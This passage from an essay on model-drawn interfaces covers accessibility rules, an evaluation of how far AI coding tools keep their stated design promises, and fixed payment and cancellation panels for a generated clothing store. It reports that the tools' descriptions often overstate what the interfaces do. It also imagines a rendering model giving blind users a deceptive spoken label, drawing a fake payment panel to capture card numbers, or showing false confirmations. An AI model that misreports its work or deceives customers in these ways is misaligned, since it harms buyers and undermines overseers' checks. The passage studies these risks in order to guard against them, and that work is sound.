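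Speed is a lesser problem. ScreenVLM takes about 0.28 seconds per screenshot on a high-end Nvidia chip, so at 24 frames a second its description would lag six or seven frames behind the screen. That delay would be acceptable once the screen has stopped changing, but too long to track a moving button.

Recovering structure from pixels also fits poorly with the wording of WCAG, which counts information as readable by software only if it comes from data the author supplied. A screen reader that guesses the structure on the user's own computer may help that user a lot, but it would not make the operator compliant with rule 4.1.2.

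### Why a description can be wrong about its own screen

One might expect a model to describe its own work accurately. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, tested something close to this. They gave 24 design tasks to five tools that write interfaces as code: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. These tools also explain their designs, with promises such as tabs that work from the keyboard. Two evaluators compared each promise that was specific enough to check with the finished interface and gave it 1 point if the tool had kept it, 0.5 if it had kept it partly and 0 if it had not. A tool's score is the average:

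(N_full + 0.5 × N_partial) / N_total

Across 120 interfaces, the mean score was 0.75. The team summarises this as roughly 25% of the stated design reasoning missing from the interface, but partial successes count towards that 25%. If half of the stated reasoning were implemented fully and the other half partly, the score would also be 0.75, with nothing entirely missing. Claude scored highest, at 0.87, and Firebase Studio lowest, at 0.53.

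Promises about behaviour scored lower than promises about appearance, with means of 0.66 for functional tasks and 0.81 for styling. This makes oversight harder, because an overseer can spot a wrong colour by looking but has to operate the interface to find out that its error messages never appear.

These explanations were prose for users, not lists of controls, so the study is only indirect evidence about parallel descriptions. It does suggest that a description is much more useful if the software draws the screen from it than if the model writes it alongside the screen.

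Even when a screen is drawn from a description, the two may not match. An agent that reads the DOM of an ordinary web page may find text that styling has hidden from people, and Muryn and colleagues found similar mismatches in Mac applications. Some accessibility trees listed elements that had disappeared behind a pop-up, and others gave the wrong position for a button.

A2UI's format deliberately allows the visible and spoken labels to differ. If a developer or model supplies a separate accessibility label, assistive software must announce it instead of the visible one. In the specification's example, a screen reader announces a "Submit" button as "Send Form". The feature is meant to give blind users clearer names, but nothing in it would stop a model from showing "Cancel subscription" to sighted users and announcing "Keep subscription" to blind ones. Another WCAG rule, 2.5.3, requires the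 spoken name to contain the visible words, which the "Send Form" example does not do. Software could enforce this rule automatically.

Mismatches are much easier to find in coded interfaces. A browser draws the page from the DOM by fixed rules, so an inspector who finds a hidden element can usually reproduce it and show it to the developer. If a model that draws the screen departs from its description in one session out of a hundred, the inspector may never see it.

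### Pixels for browsing, components for commitments

An operator can use different methods for different parts of the interface. In Runway's own hybrid, even the text-heavy screens would still be pixels. A hybrid would be easier to check if a model drew the parts people explore and the operator used fixed components wherever people commit to something.

In the clothing store, it could work like this:

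| Part of the store | What draws it | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Showroom and fitting room | The model, as pixels | Prompts, product photographs and the customer's actions |
| Cart and order status | Ordinary code, beside the picture | The store's records |
| Consent and payment | A fixed panel that pauses the picture | The pending request |
| Cancellation | A fixed link beside the picture, then a fixed panel | The customer's account |

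The model could signal the store to open the payment panel, but it could not fill in the price, write the labels or choose the size of the "No thanks" button. The server would accept payments and subscription changes only from these panels. If the model painted a "Pay €50" button in the showroom, clicking it could at most open the real panel, which would show the amount in the pending request. The customer could then confirm that single transaction in the ways already described.

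Cancellation benefits most from a fixed link outside the picture, because the link stays in place whatever the model draws. The other safeguards can't help a customer who never finds the cancel button. Reviewers could test the few fixed panels once per release with the established tools for ordinary pages, and keep a dated copy of each panel as evidence.

Adding such a structure seems to take moderate work for a store that already has a working checkout, since the store could keep that checkout and put the generated showroom in front of it. A plain panel would interrupt the experience that people preferred in Runway's study, but nobody in that study was trying to pay, and a payment is a good moment for an interruption. No one seems to have tested whether customers of a generated store would mind the interruption.

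It is harder to decide what the checked structure should cover. One of Runway's demonstrations lets people build a salad by dragging ingredients into a bowl. If the renderer failed to draw the walnuts, a customer with a nut allergy could order the salad without knowing it contained them. A payment panel that listed the ingredients would give that customer a chance to notice, so the panel has to include anything that could make the order harmful, as well as the price. Another demonstration teaches combustion by letting people hold a flame to different materials. Nobody orders or agrees to anything there, so no panel would appear and a false result would go unchecked.

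The model could also draw a convincing copy of the payment panel inside the showroom. It couldn't take a payment that way, but a customer might type a card number into the copy, and those keystrokes would go to the model as ordinary input. A password manager would not fill in a drawn field, which would help warn people who rely on one. A false "Order confirmed" in the picture would contradict the order status beside it, but the customer would have to check that status to notice. The model could still use invented claims in the showroom to persuade people to buy before any panel opened.

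The hybrid solves only the smaller part of the problem for blind customers. They could pay for a coat through a panel that meets rule 4.1.2, but they couldn't find one in a showroom made only of pixels. The store could also offer an ordinary product list generated from its records, but WCAG accepts an alternative version only if it provides the same information and functions. A list can easily give sizes and prices, but it has no obvious equivalent for dragging a shirt onto a picture of the customer. The store would also have to keep the list up to date, and it would then be using code to run much of the website that the showroom was meant to replace.
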